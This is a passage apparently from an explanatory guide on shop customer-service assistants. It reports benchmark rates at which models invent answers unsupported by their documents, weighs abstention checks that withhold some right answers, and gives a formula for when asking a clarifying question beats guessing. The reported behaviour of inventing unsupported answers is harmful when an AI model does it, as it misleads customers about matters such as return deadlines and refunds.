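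Current models vary a great deal in how often they invent answers that their documents don't support. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* includes questions about things that don't exist in the documents. Mistral-Large-3 invented an answer to 28.4% of them with 32,000 tokens of input and to 40.0% with 128,000. GLM-4.6's rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6% with longer inputs, while Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 9.6% at 128,000. A shop that tests its assistant with one short product page therefore can't assume that the assistant will invent as few answers when the input contains the whole catalogue.

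Declining to answer also removes some right answers. The figures below are a rough estimate of how many, calculated from the rounded scores in a 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which a model declined if its two answers to a question disagreed.

| Model | Answered, without check | Answered, with check | Answers right, without check | Answers right, with check | Errors avoided per right answer lost |
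|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 70% | 72% | 87% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 56% | 53% | 75% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 54% | 55% | 63% | 3.3 |

GPT-5 answered far fewer questions with the check, but most of the answers it withheld were wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check is worthwhile only if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. A wrong answer about a return deadline surely does that much harm, but a bad film suggestion may not.

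These were difficult factual questions that the models answered from memory. A shop's assistant with a good record in its input should lose fewer right answers, because its answers are less likely to vary. The check addresses unstable guesses, but not an association so strong that the model gives the same wrong return period twice.

Asking the user can preserve the answer. Suppose a customer wants to know whether they can still return a laptop but doesn't mention the delivery date. Let $c$ be the chance that the assistant's guess would be right, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $q$ the cost of troubling the customer with a question, where a right answer is worth 1. If the customer's reply would settle the matter, asking is worth $1 - q$, so it beats guessing when

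$$q < (1 - c)(1 + L)$$

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong guess and an 80% chance of guessing right, asking is better unless the question itself carries a penalty above 0.8, nearly the whole value of the answer. With a 95% chance of guessing right, the limit is 0.2. Asking about every detail would therefore be irritating, but guessing the delivery date could easily cost the customer a refund.

A model that asks the user for missing details can avoid early assumptions that might mislead it later in a long conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* gives some indirect support for asking, since models recovered much of their performance once the user's intention was explicit. Asking works only when the user knows the answer. A customer can give the delivery date but not a refund time missing from the shop's record, so the assistant has to say it doesn't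 know the refund time or pass the question to staff.
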